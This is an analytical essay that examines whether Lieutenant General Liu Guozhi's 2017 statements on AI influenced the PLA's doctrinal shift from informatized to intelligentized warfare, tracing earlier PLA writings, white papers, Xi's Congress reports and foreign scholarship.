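# Liu Guozhi and the PLA's shift from informatized to intelligentized warfare

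## Liu Guozhi's office and how PLA doctrine is made

Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi (刘国治) is a Chinese military scientist. From 2016 to 2021 he headed the Science and Technology Commission of the Central Military Commission (CMC). The CMC, chaired by Xi Jinping, is the Communist Party body that commands the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. In 2017 Liu made two known public statements about artificial intelligence (AI) and war. He predicted a revolution in military affairs, meaning a change in technology, organization and methods deep enough to alter how wars are won, and said that AI gave China a chance to overtake its rivals.

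Around the same time, official Chinese texts began to use a new term, "intelligentized" warfare, alongside the older "informatized" warfare. Foreign analysts often quote Liu when they explain the change. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, cites him as an example of the prominent PLA figures who see an opportunity in it. But Liu could be a good example of this view without having caused it, and judging his influence requires knowing what his office did and which PLA texts carry authority.

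### Liu's career

Liu was born in Liaoning province in November 1960. He earned three degrees at Tsinghua University, the last a doctorate in 1992, and specialized in microwaves. In 1986 he joined the Northwest Institute of Nuclear Technology, and he rose through the nuclear test establishment to command China's nuclear test base. The Chinese Academy of Sciences elected him a member in 2009. The next year he became a deputy head of the General Armaments Department, which then ran the PLA's weapons programs, and in 2014 he took over its science and technology committee. Xi's reorganization of the PLA abolished that committee in January 2016 and created the CMC Science and Technology Commission, with Liu as its first head. In October 2017 he joined the Party's 19th Central Committee, which had about two hundred full members. His published career record includes no combat command or post at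 the academies that write strategy.

He left the commission in 2021 and was succeeded by Vice Admiral Zhao Xiaozhe. A Central Committee plenum confirmed Zhao's expulsion from the Party in October 2026, according to yam News' *33人遭開除黨籍軍方占16人 解放軍報喊從嚴治黨* (2026). Caixin's *中国工程院撤下军委科技委原主任、海军中将赵晓哲院士简历* (2026) reported in August that Liu's name no longer appeared on the list of academicians, but gave neither a reason nor a date for his removal.

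### What the commission does

*The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) lists fifteen departments, offices and commissions under the CMC, plus a joint operations command center. Liu ran one of the fifteen but did not sit on the CMC itself. Descriptions such as CSET's "formerly of the Central Military Commission" can suggest that he did.

The commission's stated duties are to manage strategy for defense science and technology, promote frontier research, and bring civilian science into military work. Its staff draw up research plans, fund projects too early or too risky for ordinary weapons programs, and hold contests in which universities, companies and military laboratories compete on a set problem. A separate organ, the Equipment Development Department, buys and fields weapons. Foreign writers often compare the commission to DARPA,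 the American agency for advanced military research. The comparison is loose because the commission also has a planning role, but the director of either body would not be expected to write military doctrine.

In China, too, other organizations do that work. The CMC decides what kind of war the PLA should prepare for. The Joint Staff Department, whose chief has normally sat on the CMC, handles combat planning and joint operations. The Academy of Military Science studies how war is changing and drafts much of the PLA's operational guidance, while the National Defense University teaches senior officers and publishes its own strategy textbooks.

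Liu's commission could still matter to all of them, because people who write about future war need someone to tell them what technology will make possible. After 2016, the PLA's chief science planners reported directly to the CMC instead of through the armaments department. This gave Liu better access than his predecessors had, but no authority over the text.

### Mechanized, informatized, intelligentized

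PLA writers divide modern warfare into stages by the technology that matters most in each. The task of destroying an enemy artillery battery shows how the stages differ.

In mechanized warfare (机械化战争), engines, armor and firepower decide the outcome. To destroy an artillery battery, for example, the attacker locates it with scouts or from its own fire, then attacks it with tanks, bombers or heavier shellfire. The side with more machines, and more fuel to move them, has the advantage. The tank battles of the Second World War are the standard example.

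In informatized warfare (信息化战争), networks, sensors and the use of information decide the outcome. For example, a drone films an enemy artillery battery and sends its coordinates over a data link to a headquarters, where an officer picks a launcher. A guided rocket hits the guns a few minutes later. The launcher may be no more powerful than one from 1943, but one side now knows where the target is and can send its location to a weapon before the target moves. American forces did this on a large scale in the Gulf War of 1991, which made a deep impression on Chinese officers.

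Intelligentized warfare (智能化战争) is the stage that PLA writers expect next, in which AI matters as much as information technology does in informatized warfare. For example, a commander orders a group of drones to clear an area of artillery and sets limits on what they may attack. Software in the drones searches the ground, recognizes the guns, divides the targets among the aircraft and adjusts when the enemy shoots some drones down. People still set the aim, but machines make many of the judgments that officers at headquarters made before, and make them faster.

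The stages overlap, so an army can be buying trucks, data links and learning software at the same time. CSET notes that in October 2017 Xi was still calling for the PLA to achieve basic mechanization by 2020, and only to make progress toward informatization by then.

A second complication, more important for judging Liu, is that the related noun, intelligentization (智能化), has both a modest and an ambitious sense. CSET defines it broadly, as the use of AI and other advanced technologies for defense. An officer can favor intelligentization in that sense and think only that the PLA should have smarter weapons. An officer who speaks of intelligentized *warfare* is claiming that war itself is entering a new stage, with consequences for organization, training and command. Official English translations often render the Chinese word as "smart" or "intelligent", which blurs the difference further.

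### Which texts carry authority

The PLA does not publish a ranking of its own texts, so the order below is inferred from who issues each kind of text and what results from it.

| Kind of text | Who issues it | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Military strategic guidelines; the leader's report to the Party Congress | The Party leadership and the CMC | What kind of war to prepare for, and the main goals for the armed forces |
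| Defense white papers | The State Council's information office | The public account of policy |
| Operational regulations | The CMC | How units plan and fight |
| Textbooks such as the *Science of Military Strategy* (战略学) | The Academy of Military Science; the National Defense University | What officers study; no force as orders |
| Articles in *PLA Daily* | The CMC's newspaper | The leadership's line, or one author's argument, depending on the byline |
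| Interviews with individual officers | The officer and the outlet | The officer's view |

The military strategic guidelines (军事战略方针) are the PLA's highest-level statement of what kind of war to prepare for, and they rarely change. The Party leader usually announces a new guideline in a speech to senior officers, and outsiders learn of it later and only in part. Staff then rewrite regulations, training programs and equipment plans to fit, which can take years. Jiang Zemin announced a new guideline in January 1993, and the operational regulations implementing it came out in 1999.

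The table places white papers above regulations because they are more useful to a researcher tracing official thinking. Most regulations are secret, and they concern how to fight the war that the leadership has already chosen. One could argue for the reverse order, since a brigade commander must obey regulations but can ignore white papers.

Textbooks need careful reading because their writers have the standing of their institutions behind them, but part of their job is to think ahead of current policy. A new idea in the *Science of Military Strategy* is good evidence that senior PLA scholars take it seriously, but weaker evidence that the CMC has adopted it.

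The authority of an article in *PLA Daily* (解放军报) depends on its byline. A "commentator" article gives the leadership's line. yam News reported that on 30 October 2026, the morning after a Central Committee plenum closed, the paper's commentator called on the whole force to carry out the plenum's decisions on Party discipline. A signed piece on the theory page presents its author's own argument, and authors there disagree with one another. An article signed by an institution, such as a research department of the Academy of Military Science, has more authority than a signed theory piece but less than a commentator article.

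An interview with Liu, such as the one he gave in March 2017, belongs in the bottom row despite his rank. A serving lieutenant general would hardly give the press a view that his superiors had forbidden, so his words are fair evidence of what a senior officer could say in public at the time. He was the official responsible for the commission's plans and projects, so his statements about them are about as good as any evidence an outsider can get. When he discussed the future form of war, he was giving his opinion as a well-placed scientist.

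### The guideline in force in 2017

When Liu spoke, the PLA was preparing to win "informatized local wars". A local war is one limited in area and aims, such as a conflict over Taiwan or a disputed border. The leadership had adopted this wording in 2014, and the government confirmed it publicly in a May 2015 white paper, *China's Military Strategy*. The official English version translates the same Chinese term as "informationized".

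The 1993 guideline concerned local wars under modern, especially high-technology, conditions. In 2004 the leadership changed this to local wars "under conditions of informatization", and ten years later it dropped "under conditions of". To PLA readers, the deletion meant that information technology had gone from being the setting of a war to being its defining feature. If the leadership took a decade to make even this small change in wording, the move from "informatized" to "intelligentized" would be a large one, and a single general's remarks would be unlikely to cause it without considerable support from elsewhere.

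The 2015 white paper also shows why the mere appearance of the word 智能化 proves little. In a passage on world trends, it described weapons as increasingly "long-range, precise, smart, stealthy and unmanned", where "smart" translates 智能化. The same passage described war as a whole as accelerating toward informatization. So nearly two years before Liu's March interview, an official text already used 智能化 for one quality of weapons among several, but not for war as a whole.

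### Three tests of influence

The claim that Liu influenced doctrine means that some official text would have been different without him. Three kinds of evidence are relevant to this claim.

One test is priority, meaning whether Liu made the point before other PLA writers did. This is the easiest test to fail, since a single earlier article would show that he did not originate the idea. Passing it is never final, because an earlier document may exist among the many that the PLA keeps secret.

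If Liu's distinctive phrases reappear in later official texts, that is evidence of his influence. "Intelligentization" is too common to count, and so is "revolution in military affairs", which Chinese officers had used for decades. An unusual comparison, or a definition with the same parts in the same order, would be much stronger evidence.

One test of Liu's influence is whether anyone can show how his views got from his office to the people who drafted the text. Good evidence would be his name on a drafting group, a commission study that the drafters acknowledged, or a drafter's account of consulting him.

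Even if Liu used a phrase before it appeared in an official document, that does not prove the drafters took it from him. Suppose that he used an unusual phrase in March 2017 and a white paper used it two years later. The published record would look the same whether the drafters took the phrase from Liu, from a closed CMC plan that he had also read, from a textbook that he and they both used, or from American writing that many PLA strategists were following.

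Liu's seat on the Central Committee could not have given him influence over the most important text of 2017, Xi's report to the 19th Party Congress, because Xi delivered it on 18 October and the Congress elected the new Central Committee, including Liu, on 24 October. Liu was also one of nearly 2,300 delegates to the Congress, but drafters work on a leader's report for months before the delegates gather. His post at the commission is a more likely route, since from 2016 he could send papers directly to the CMC. Showing that he influenced the report this way would require evidence that he sent a paper on this subject and that the drafters used it. Without such evidence, his influence would be unproven but not ruled out, since the PLA does not open its drafting files.

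## The March 2017 interview and the PLA writings before it

Liu gave the first of his two statements while attending the National People's Congress, China's legislature, as a delegate. *PLA Daily* ran the interview on 7 March 2017 under the headline 人大代表刘国治：人工智能将加速军事变革进程 ("National People's Congress delegate Liu Guozhi: artificial intelligence will accelerate the process of military transformation"). Premier Li Keqiang had just included AI in the government's annual work report for the first time. *NPC deputy calls for national strategy to develop AI* (Liu Zheng, 2017) reports that on 6 March another delegate, Lei Jun, the founder of the phone maker Xiaomi, called for national planning on AI and cited the success of the Go-playing program AlphaGo.

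English readers know the interview mostly through Elsa Kania, an American analyst of the PLA. She quoted it in a June 2017 essay, *China's Quest for an AI Revolution in Warfare*, and returned to it that November in a longer report, *Battlefield Singularity*. She quotes a few short phrases in translation and paraphrases the rest, so any argument that depends on Liu's exact wording would need the Chinese original.

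### What Liu said

Liu said that the world was "on the eve of a new scientific and technological revolution" and "entering the era of intelligentization" because AI and its applications were advancing rapidly.

He expected AI to fundamentally change the makeup of military units, the way they operate, their equipment systems, and their "models of combat power generation". Kania translates the first of these as "programming", but Liu probably meant organization, because the Chinese for the composition of a force (编成) sounds the same as the word for computer programming (编程). The last phrase is PLA jargon for how an armed force turns people, money and machines into the ability to fight. An army that once grew stronger by adding tanks might later do so by adding data links, and later still by improving the software that its drones share. The PLA had used the phrase as a slogan for informatization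 since about 2010.

Liu said these changes would lead to a profound military revolution. In her June essay, Kania gives the Chinese term as 军事革命, but the headline uses the milder 军事变革, "military transformation". Official translators have sometimes rendered both as "revolution in military affairs", so the difference may be slight.

Liu said that the PLA, faced with disruptive technology, must seize the chance of "overtaking on the bend", and he warned, "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!" A disruptive technology, in this sense, reduces the value of what the leading side already has. For instance, a navy might spend decades learning to operate aircraft carriers and then meet swarms of drones that cost a fraction as much.

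Foreign writers rarely quote the rest of the interview, which is closer to Liu's job. He called human-machine hybrid intelligence (人机混合) the highest form of future intelligence, predicting that machines would think together with people rather than replace commanders. He also wanted to avoid duplicated work and set unified standards for the military's use of civilian research. His commission had the power to act on this, and in August 2017 it and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued a five-year plan for combining military and civilian science.

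### Wang Kebin, the Third Offset and Pang Hongliang

In a 2015 article for *China Military Science*, the journal of the Academy of Military Science, Major General Wang Kebin described intelligentization as the third stage of military development in China's "information revolution." Wang had headed the informatization department of the old General Staff Department. The first stage, digitalization (数字化), puts information into a form that machines can handle, as when a headquarters replaces its paper maps with files. The second, networkization (网络化), connects the machines, so that a ship and an aircraft can work from the same map. In the third, the machines also help to interpret the information. According to Kania, intelligentization appealed to the PLA because informatization had left it with more data than it could process and use effectively.

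Wang and Liu agreed that the PLA should master intelligentization next, but Wang considered it the final stage of the information revolution, while Liu spoke of a new era. This difference was still unresolved in January 2017, when Yang Xueshan, a former senior official of the industry ministry, published an article on the PLA's news site titled "Intelligentization is the Core of Informatization". Someone who agreed with Yang could welcome AI without expecting it to bring a new kind of war.

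The United States considerably influenced the bolder view. In November 2014 Chuck Hagel, then the US defense secretary, announced an effort that became known as the Third Offset strategy. In American usage, an offset is a technical lead that cancels a rival's advantage in something else, usually numbers. Nuclear weapons served this purpose in the 1950s, and precision weapons and stealth did from the 1970s. For the third, the Pentagon looked to AI, robotics, autonomous systems and big data. China Brief's *Chinese Perceptions of the "Third Offset Strategy"* reported in October 2016 that PLA scholars were following the plan closely.

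They had reason to take it seriously, because the PLA had failed to keep pace with the previous round of technology. Kania found in its writings a fear of another "generational gap" with the American forces, and of a "technological surprise attack" if the gap opened. *A Chinese Perspective on the US Third Offset Strategy* records that some Chinese analysts called the strategy a trap to draw China and Russia into an arms race, or a hoax to hide American weaknesses, while others saw a real attempt to regain technological superiority. Liu's warning about being disrupted fits better with this last view, although nothing Kania quotes from the interview mentions the Third Offset.

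Pang Hongliang, a professor at the PLA's National Defense University, was one of those who studied the American plan. On 28 January 2016 he published "The Intelligentization Military Revolution Starts to Dawn" (智能化军事革命曙光初现) in *PLA Daily*. The title already contains Liu's main forecast, more than thirteen months before the interview. According to Kania, Pang had been writing about this kind of warfare since the early 2000s, when he published a book on it. That was more than ten years before Liu's interview, so Liu did not introduce the idea to the PLA.

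### AlphaGo and the writings of 2016

Pang's article also came before the event that did most to spread the idea, AlphaGo's defeat of the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, won by four games to one. Go is an ancient Chinese game of encirclement, and Chinese officers were used to thinking of it as a model of strategy. In *PLA Daily* in June 2017, two PLA writers, Chen Yufei and Zhou Tao, compared the board to the battlefield and the player to a commander planning a campaign. If a program could beat the best player, perhaps it could also advise or outthink a general.

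AlphaGo had also found moves that human players had never devised. In *The Next U.S.-China Arms Race*, published in The National Interest two days after Liu's interview, Kania inferred that AI might reveal ways of waging war that nobody had imagined. The match also renewed interest in Deep Green, a DARPA program from the mid-2000s that was meant to generate courses of action for a commander in battle, compare them and predict their results. Major General Hu Xiaofeng, who led the PLA's work on war games, analyzed Deep Green in a July 2016 lecture on making command systems intelligent.

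The comparison with Go is weaker than it looks because both players see the whole board, take turns and obey the same rules, while an enemy in war hides his forces and may attack the computer. Some PLA writers urged restraint. In September 2017 Li Renbo and Huang Jin published "cool thinking" on the enthusiasm for AI. Kania cites them for the view that AI is not "all powerful" and that the PLA should choose AI applications according to real military needs.

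In the spring of 2016, though, the match prompted a burst of writing. On 18 March, three days after the last game, Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College published "Artificial Intelligence: Disruptively Changing the Rules of the Game". Chen expected combat to become too fast for human minds, a point he called a battlefield "singularity". Machines would then do most of the fighting, and people would plan, administer and command. Chen had linked AI to disruption, and to changes in how forces are organized, almost a year before Liu did.

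On 2 April *China Military Science* published a summary of a workshop on the match and on "the intelligentization of military command and decision-making". The participants came from the Academy of Military Science, the National Defense University and the National University of Defense Technology. Kania cites the summary as a source for the idea that AI will matter as much in future war as information technology does now. Liu's "era of intelligentization" rests on this idea, and people much more closely involved than Liu in writing doctrine were discussing it within weeks of the match.

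Guo Ruobing and Si Guangya had already used the word "era" in July 2016, when they wrote in the same journal about the challenges to military command as the "era of intelligentization" (智能化时代) drew near. Eight months later, Liu said the world was entering it. In the title of their June 2016 article, Jia Daojin, of the Academy's strategy department, and Zhou Hongmei predicted a military transformation within twenty to thirty years, but Kania reports no date from Liu.

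### From the Joint Staff Department to February 2017

The most important of the earlier texts is an August 2016 article in *Qiushi* (求是), the Party's theoretical journal. The CMC Joint Staff Department published it under its own name and presented it as a study of Xi's remarks during his inspection of the CMC's joint operations command center. The department called for using the "tremendous potential" of AI in operational command, planning and decision support, and for building AI, big data and cloud computing into the joint command system.

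Liu and the department partly agree on how forces would operate. In the passages Kania cites, the department asked for better tools for commanders but, unlike Liu, did not forecast a military revolution. Still, the department, which is responsible for joint operations, had publicly asked for AI in command nearly seven months before Liu spoke. If later official texts stress intelligent command, the department's article is a more plausible source for them than Liu's interview.

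By early 2017 *PLA Daily* was using the full phrase "intelligentized warfare" in its headlines. On 23 January it published "Artificial Intelligence Opens the Door to Intelligentized Warfare", by Zhu Qichao, Wang Jingling and Li Daguang. Zhu directed a center for strategic studies at the National University of Defense Technology, and Li taught at the National Defense University. Kania cites the article for the view that data is the strategic resource of the information age and becomes more valuable as AI becomes able to mine it. She also cites a version credited to Li alone for three expected uses of AI: unmanned weapons, support for commanders' decisions, and the extension of human stamina, skill and intellect. Two of these match Liu's forecasts about equipment and methods of operation.

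On 16 February Chen Yufei and Xia Wenjun, the latter affiliated with the Academy of Military Science, followed with "Intelligentized Warfare Quietly Strikes" (智能化战争悄然来袭). The title shows that the term "intelligentized warfare" was in print by then, though not how closely their reasoning resembled Liu's. It also goes further than Liu does in the excerpts Kania quotes, where he speaks of an era of intelligentization and a military revolution but does not use that term.

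On 23 February, twelve days before the interview came out, Kania's testimony *Chinese Advances in Unmanned Systems and the Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2017) described the PLA's path toward "intelligentized" warfare to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. She could describe the concept without Liu's interview because the other writings were already in print.

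### What Liu added

Liu therefore coined little of the interview's vocabulary. Even the idea of a military revolution had appeared earlier, in August 2014, when Xi told the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, that a global military revolution was under way and that China must "vigorously advance military innovation".

Liu added the authority of his office. Pang, Zhu and Chen Hanghui were academics, and a reader could take their articles as one side of a debate. When the head of the CMC's science commission said that AI would change the armed forces from top to bottom, PLA laboratories and defense companies had reason to listen, since he might be hinting at where the money would go. This gave him some influence, though more over research than over doctrine. His rank also kept him to permitted views, which makes the interview weaker evidence of original thinking.

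Liu's forecast was also unusually broad, covering organization, operations, equipment and combat power in one prediction. The Joint Staff Department had written about command, Chen Hanghui about machines taking over the fighting, and Li Daguang about particular uses of AI. But Liu's prediction was vague. In Kania's account, he does not explain how AI would bring about any of the four changes, so a later official text could agree with all of them without having drawn on his forecast.

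Liu's warning, "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!", does not appear in the passages Kania quotes from the earlier texts, and it is memorable enough that it would be worth noticing if an official document repeated it. But Chen Hanghui had already called AI disruptive, and "disrupt or be disrupted" was a familiar business slogan. I would credit Liu with using the sentence in a military context, but not with the idea behind it.

 

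The publication dates do not rule out that Liu gave private advice earlier. Kania found a single source, from October 2016, that mentions a CMC expert group on intelligent unmanned systems. If Liu's commission was involved in such groups, he may have been shaping opinion inside the PLA before he said anything in public.

Kania's reading of the interview grew more cautious during 2017. In June, citing Liu first, she wrote that the PLA "recognizes and seeks to capitalize on" the move to intelligentized warfare "at the highest levels". By November she wrote only that it "appears to recognize and intend to capitalize upon" the move. She still used Liu's prediction of a "profound military revolution" as the epigraph to a chapter, which may help explain why other foreign analysts quote him so often.

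In her November report, Kania also warned against treating any such statement as settled policy. She wrote that the PLA did not appear to have an official strategy for AI beyond a general emphasis on military innovation, and that technical officers probably differed from operational commanders. Liu was a technical officer. She learned from conversations with PLA academics that they knew the concept and that some had begun to teach it, but she found no "coherent, consensus set of ideas or theories" about AI in war.

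The disagreement continued after Xi endorsed military intelligentization in October 2017. In *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021) surveyed 52 articles that Chinese official and military outlets published between that month and December 2020. Most of the writers did not explicitly define intelligent warfare, and they disagreed about how far machines should act without human control. Pollpeter and Kerrigan concluded that the PLA had not yet reached an official understanding of the fundamental attributes of intelligent warfare.

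## Xi's 2017 Congress report, the 2019 white paper and later official texts

### The State Council's AI plan

The first major official text on AI after Liu's March interview came from a civilian body, the State Council, which is China's cabinet. Its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), issued in July, set targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030. By 2030 the State Council wanted China to be the world's main center of AI innovation. Most of the plan deals with research, industry and public services, but the State Council also intended to "elevate national defense strength" through AI. By 2025 it expected wide use of AI in manufacturing, medicine, cities, farming and "national defense construction".

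The plan's passage on civil-military integration is more specific, listing command decisions, simulated operations and defense equipment as uses for AI. The Joint Staff Department had asked for AI in command a year earlier, in *Qiushi*, so the list is no clear sign of Liu's influence. But the same passage also calls for common technical standards for military and civilian AI. Liu had asked for unified standards in March, and his commission was responsible for them. This is the most likely sign of his office's influence on the plan, if there was any, although officials had promoted shared standards for years as part of civil-military integration. His commission, the CMC Science and Technology Commission, was certainly involved afterward, as one of fifteen agencies in an office the government set up in November 2017 to carry out the plan.

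Liu's interest in joining human and machine intelligence also has a counterpart in the plan, in which the State Council named "hybrid and enhanced intelligence" as one of eight fields of basic theory for scientists to pursue. However, Pan Yunhe, a computer scientist and former vice president of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, had already included it in a program for "AI 2.0" that he published in December 2016. His program also covered swarm intelligence, autonomous systems and other fields that became research themes of the plan. The State Council also wrote that AI was helping to raise the economy and society "from digitization and networkization to intelligentization", the same three stages that Wang Kebin had listed in the same order in 2015.

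The State Council shared Liu's hope that China could catch up quickly, and wrote of "leapfrog development", in which a country skips or compresses stages its rivals went through. But it focused on national competitiveness and did not discuss how AI would change the way military units are organized or generate combat power.

### Xi's report to the 19th Party Congress

In his Congress report on 18 October 2017, Xi told the PLA to speed up "military intelligentization" (军事智能化). The official English translation reads "speed up development of intelligent military". Hu Jintao's report to the previous Congress, in 2012, contained no similar instruction.

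Xi did not define the term or set a date for it. The phrase appears in the middle of a list of tasks, next to joint operations based on networked information systems, and it refers to the armed forces, not to war. *CPC sets three timed goals for national defense*, from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, lists his targets, beginning with the 2020 goals for mechanization and informatization. Hu had set the same two goals for the same year, and the PLA could have met both without fielding any AI systems. Xi said China would basically complete the modernization of its forces by 2035 and the PLA would be a "world-class force" by mid-century.

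Two of Liu's themes appear in Xi's remarks on defense. Xi said China must adapt to a new global military revolution, and he treated military-civilian integration as a national strategy. But he had spoken of the revolution in 2014 and had made military-civilian integration a national strategy in 2015, so he need not have taken either theme from Liu. Elsewhere in the report, Xi named disruptive technologies among the priorities for making China a country of innovators but did not connect them with war. He did not mention overtaking on the bend or hybrid intelligence.

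Xi's October 2017 report gave the term "intelligentization" more authority, because officers who had been arguing for their own view or their institution's could now cite him.

### The 2019 white paper

*China's National Defense in the New Era* (2019), published by the State Council Information Office as the first defense white paper since 2015, mentions intelligentized war in half a sentence. According to the official English version, war is evolving "towards informationized warfare, and intelligent warfare is on the horizon".

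The Chinese text makes intelligentized war sound a little closer than "on the horizon" does, because 初现端倪 means that the first signs have appeared. The official translation also omits a word from the first half of the sentence. Jamestown Foundation's *The Chinese Military Reforms and Transforms in the "New Era"* includes it, describing war as "accelerating in its evolution towards informatized warfare". In both languages, war is still moving towards informatized war, and intelligentized war has only begun to appear. In a 2019 commentary, NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defense ministry, found that the paper "hints at an awareness of a new form of war", and the sentence supports little more than that.

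Otherwise the passage stays close to the 2015 white paper. The list of weapon qualities, "long-range precision, intelligent, stealthy or unmanned", is almost the same. The passage adds that armed forces are adopting AI faster, along with other technologies such as quantum information and cloud computing.

In the white paper, the State Council Information Office wrote that the PLA "has yet to complete the task of mechanization" and urgently needs better informatization. It also wrote that China faces "risks from technology surprise and growing technological generation gap" and that the PLA "still lags far behind the world's leading militaries". The admission about mechanization was probably sincere, since the deadline was less than eighteen months away and the defense ministry's spokesman did not announce until November 2020 that the PLA had basically met it. But a government that wants to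 reassure its neighbors and defend its military budget also has reasons to stress weakness, and the white paper argues at length that Chinese defense spending is reasonable.

Liu and the 2019 white paper both warned of falling behind. The white paper's terms are closer to the "generational gap" and "technological surprise attack" that Kania had found in PLA writings by 2017 than to Liu's slogan about disrupting or being disrupted. It described only the danger, while Liu also saw an opportunity for China. The white paper used "revolution in military affairs" for a change already under way, in which it said the PLA had made "great progress", while Liu used the phrase for changes that AI had yet to bring.

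### The debate in *PLA Daily*

The drafters may have been brief because PLA writers could not agree on what intelligentized war was. *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, a NIDS study by Masafumi Iida published in Japanese in October 2020 and in English in January 2022, reviews what officers and defense researchers wrote on the subject, mostly in *PLA Daily* between 2018 and early 2020. Iida found nobody who thought AI would matter little, but the writers disagreed over whether it would replace one kind of war with another.

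Li Shijiang and his co-authors, at the National Defense University, compared AI with gunpowder and the steam engine and expected "another major military revolution". Ren Zehua and Jing Bing, of the army's infantry college, called intelligentized war the highest form of informatized war. Li Dapeng, of the Naval University of Engineering, reasoned that AI is a kind of information technology, so a war fought with it is still informatized, but he allowed that AI might transform war as much as nuclear weapons had if the technology advanced far enough.

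Liu's forecast resembles Li Shijiang's. In Li's account, new technology produces new weapons, which change military formations, methods of operation and military theory. Liu had forecast changes in equipment, organization and operations in a *PLA Daily* interview sixteen months earlier. Li may have had the interview in mind, but PLA authors commonly use such a list for any revolution in military affairs, so the overlap is only weak evidence of that.

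Iida traced much of the disagreement to different expectations about AI. Writers who expect machines to match or surpass human intelligence fairly soon predict a new kind of war, while those who expect machines to remain assistants see continuity. Because the pace of AI development is a scientific question, the head of a military science commission could influence how people who write doctrine judge it.

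The prevailing view on command was the one Liu had put forward, that people and machines would decide together. The writers had no settled name for this. One of the terms that Iida records, "human-machine mixed decisions" (人机混合决定), contains Liu's word for "hybrid", but the Chinese text of the State Council's plan also uses that word, so it need not have come from him. Some writers went into much more detail than Liu. In April 2019 Yuan Yun and two co-authors, from the Academy of Military Science, proposed giving AI systems command authority in fast tactical work such as missile defense, except in politically sensitive or unusually complex cases. At the campaign level, AI could take over part of the planning and the choice of targets. People would still make the decisions to start and stop fighting, and would control weapons that could kill on a large scale.

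Iida concluded that the PLA was still concentrating on informatized local wars. He saw no new units or deployments of weapons designed for intelligentized war. He expected that if the debate converged, the result would appear in a white paper or a Party Congress report.

### A turn in doctrine, or continuity?

The military strategic guidelines would settle the matter, but outsiders cannot read them. In January 2019 Xi called on the PLA to implement a "military strategic guideline for the new era", and Chinese officials later confirmed that the strategy had changed that year. To work out what the guideline contained, Wuthnow and Fravel (2022), in *China's Military Strategy for a 'New Era'*, searched white papers, Party documents and the publications of PLA institutes for new terminology after January 2019 in any of the six components that every guideline has. Apart from the name, they found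 no change in wording that would point to a major change in strategy. They concluded that the guideline was largely "a rebranding or relabeling" of the one adopted in 2014. By their count, each of the nine strategies the leadership adopted between 1949 and 2014 had contained at least some change of substance.

Their method could miss an addition about AI that the leadership kept secret. But a guideline has to reach the people who write regulations and train troops, so a major change would probably show up in what they publish. Fravel had also judged the 2014 guideline, in the Jamestown Foundation's *China's New Military Strategy*, to be an evolution and "not a dramatic departure". If he was right both times, the PLA's basic strategy changed only modestly in the years when writing about AI was growing fastest.

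The case for a decisive change rests on the *Science of Military Strategy* that the National Defense University published in August 2020. Peyton Mayer, a doctoral student in business administration who works on military innovation, makes this case in a short commentary, *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer 2025). He argues that the textbook marks "a decisive doctrinal turn" and makes intelligentized warfare the "dominant paradigm of future conflict". He is more cautious about results, expecting shortages of advanced chips and a rigid hierarchy to hold the PLA back. He also thinks senior commanders will use AI to tighten central control instead of delegating decisions. Mayer cites the textbook as a whole and quotes no passage that gives intelligentized war the dominant place.

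In *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook*, published in China Brief, Joel Wuthnow compared the book with its 2017 predecessor, page by page in places. He found more about intelligentization than before, and most of the chapters on the individual services now treated it as a requirement. The navy chapter called for "intelligentized equipment" where the 2017 version had discussed mechanized and informatized systems. According to its postscript, the book was revised partly to keep up with a "major trend in the form of warfare", from informatization to intelligentization. This is better evidence for Mayer's view than anything Mayer quotes.

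Yet the chapter on war planning states that "intelligentized features of informationized local wars are becoming steadily more apparent". There, intelligentization is a feature of informatized war, and senior officers still study how to fight informatized local wars. The new edition kept almost the same structure, added one chapter, on logistics, and grew from 442 pages to 452. Wuthnow concluded that the book was "not a fundamental rethinking of China's military strategy".

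China Brief also reports a change that complicates the case for continuity. According to the textbook, the "basic operational form", one of the key judgments behind the guidelines, had moved from integrated joint operations to *multi-domain* integrated joint operations. These coordinate forces on land, at sea, in the air, in space, in cyberspace and across the electromagnetic spectrum, and extend to the enemy's perceptions. The clearest sign of change in the guidelines therefore concerns how the services fight together, which is not Liu's idea, although AI could help with it.

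Liu also does not appear among the people who wrote the book. The drafting team Wuthnow names consisted of Lieutenant General Xiao Tianliang, a deputy commandant of the National Defense University, and three colleagues there. They could have consulted Liu's commission without saying so. On the whole, the continuity reading fits the texts of 2019 and 2020 better than Mayer's does.

### The 2020 plenum and Xi's 2022 report

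The leadership changed its own wording in October 2020, two months after the textbook came out. In the white paper, the government had called for "integrated development of mechanization and informationization" and, separately, for faster work on an "intelligent military". The Central Committee's Fifth Plenum now called for the integrated development of mechanization, informationization and intelligentization, and set a new goal for 2027, the PLA's centenary. Integrated development could mean, for example, designing a frigate's hull, data links and target-recognition software together, instead of adding the software to a finished ship. The new wording put intelligentization on the same level as the other two processes. It also kept mechanization, which suggests that the leadership did not think AI had made the earlier stages irrelevant. It did not include any of the four changes that Liu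 predicted.

China presented military AI differently to foreign governments. In a December 2021 position paper on regulating its use, Chinese diplomats urged countries, especially major powers, to keep weapons under human control and not to seek "absolute military advantage" through AI. The government took a similar position in a November 2025 white paper on arms control. Liu's talk of seizing a chance to overtake would have been out of place in either document, so its absence is weak evidence of what the PLA believed.

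Iida had expected the debate to be resolved in a document like Xi's report to the 20th Party Congress, in October 2022. The report went further than the 2017 one, applying intelligentization to war as well as to the armed forces. Xi told the PLA to study the characteristics and laws of "informatized and intelligent warfare", where "intelligent" again translates 智能化, and to speed up the development of unmanned, intelligent combat forces. Because the report is a text of the highest rank, it is stronger evidence of a shift in official thinking than the 2020 textbook. But Xi named the two kinds of war together without saying whether one would replace the other, and his instruction to study the laws of a new kind of war implies that the PLA had not yet worked them out.

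The 2020 textbook had already referred to "informationized and intelligentized" wars, in a new section on wartime political work. Xi's drafters may have taken the phrase from the National Defense University, or both may have taken it from an internal document. Liu used neither word in the passages that Kania quotes from his interview, and he had left the commission the year before the Congress.

### The plan for 2026 to 2030

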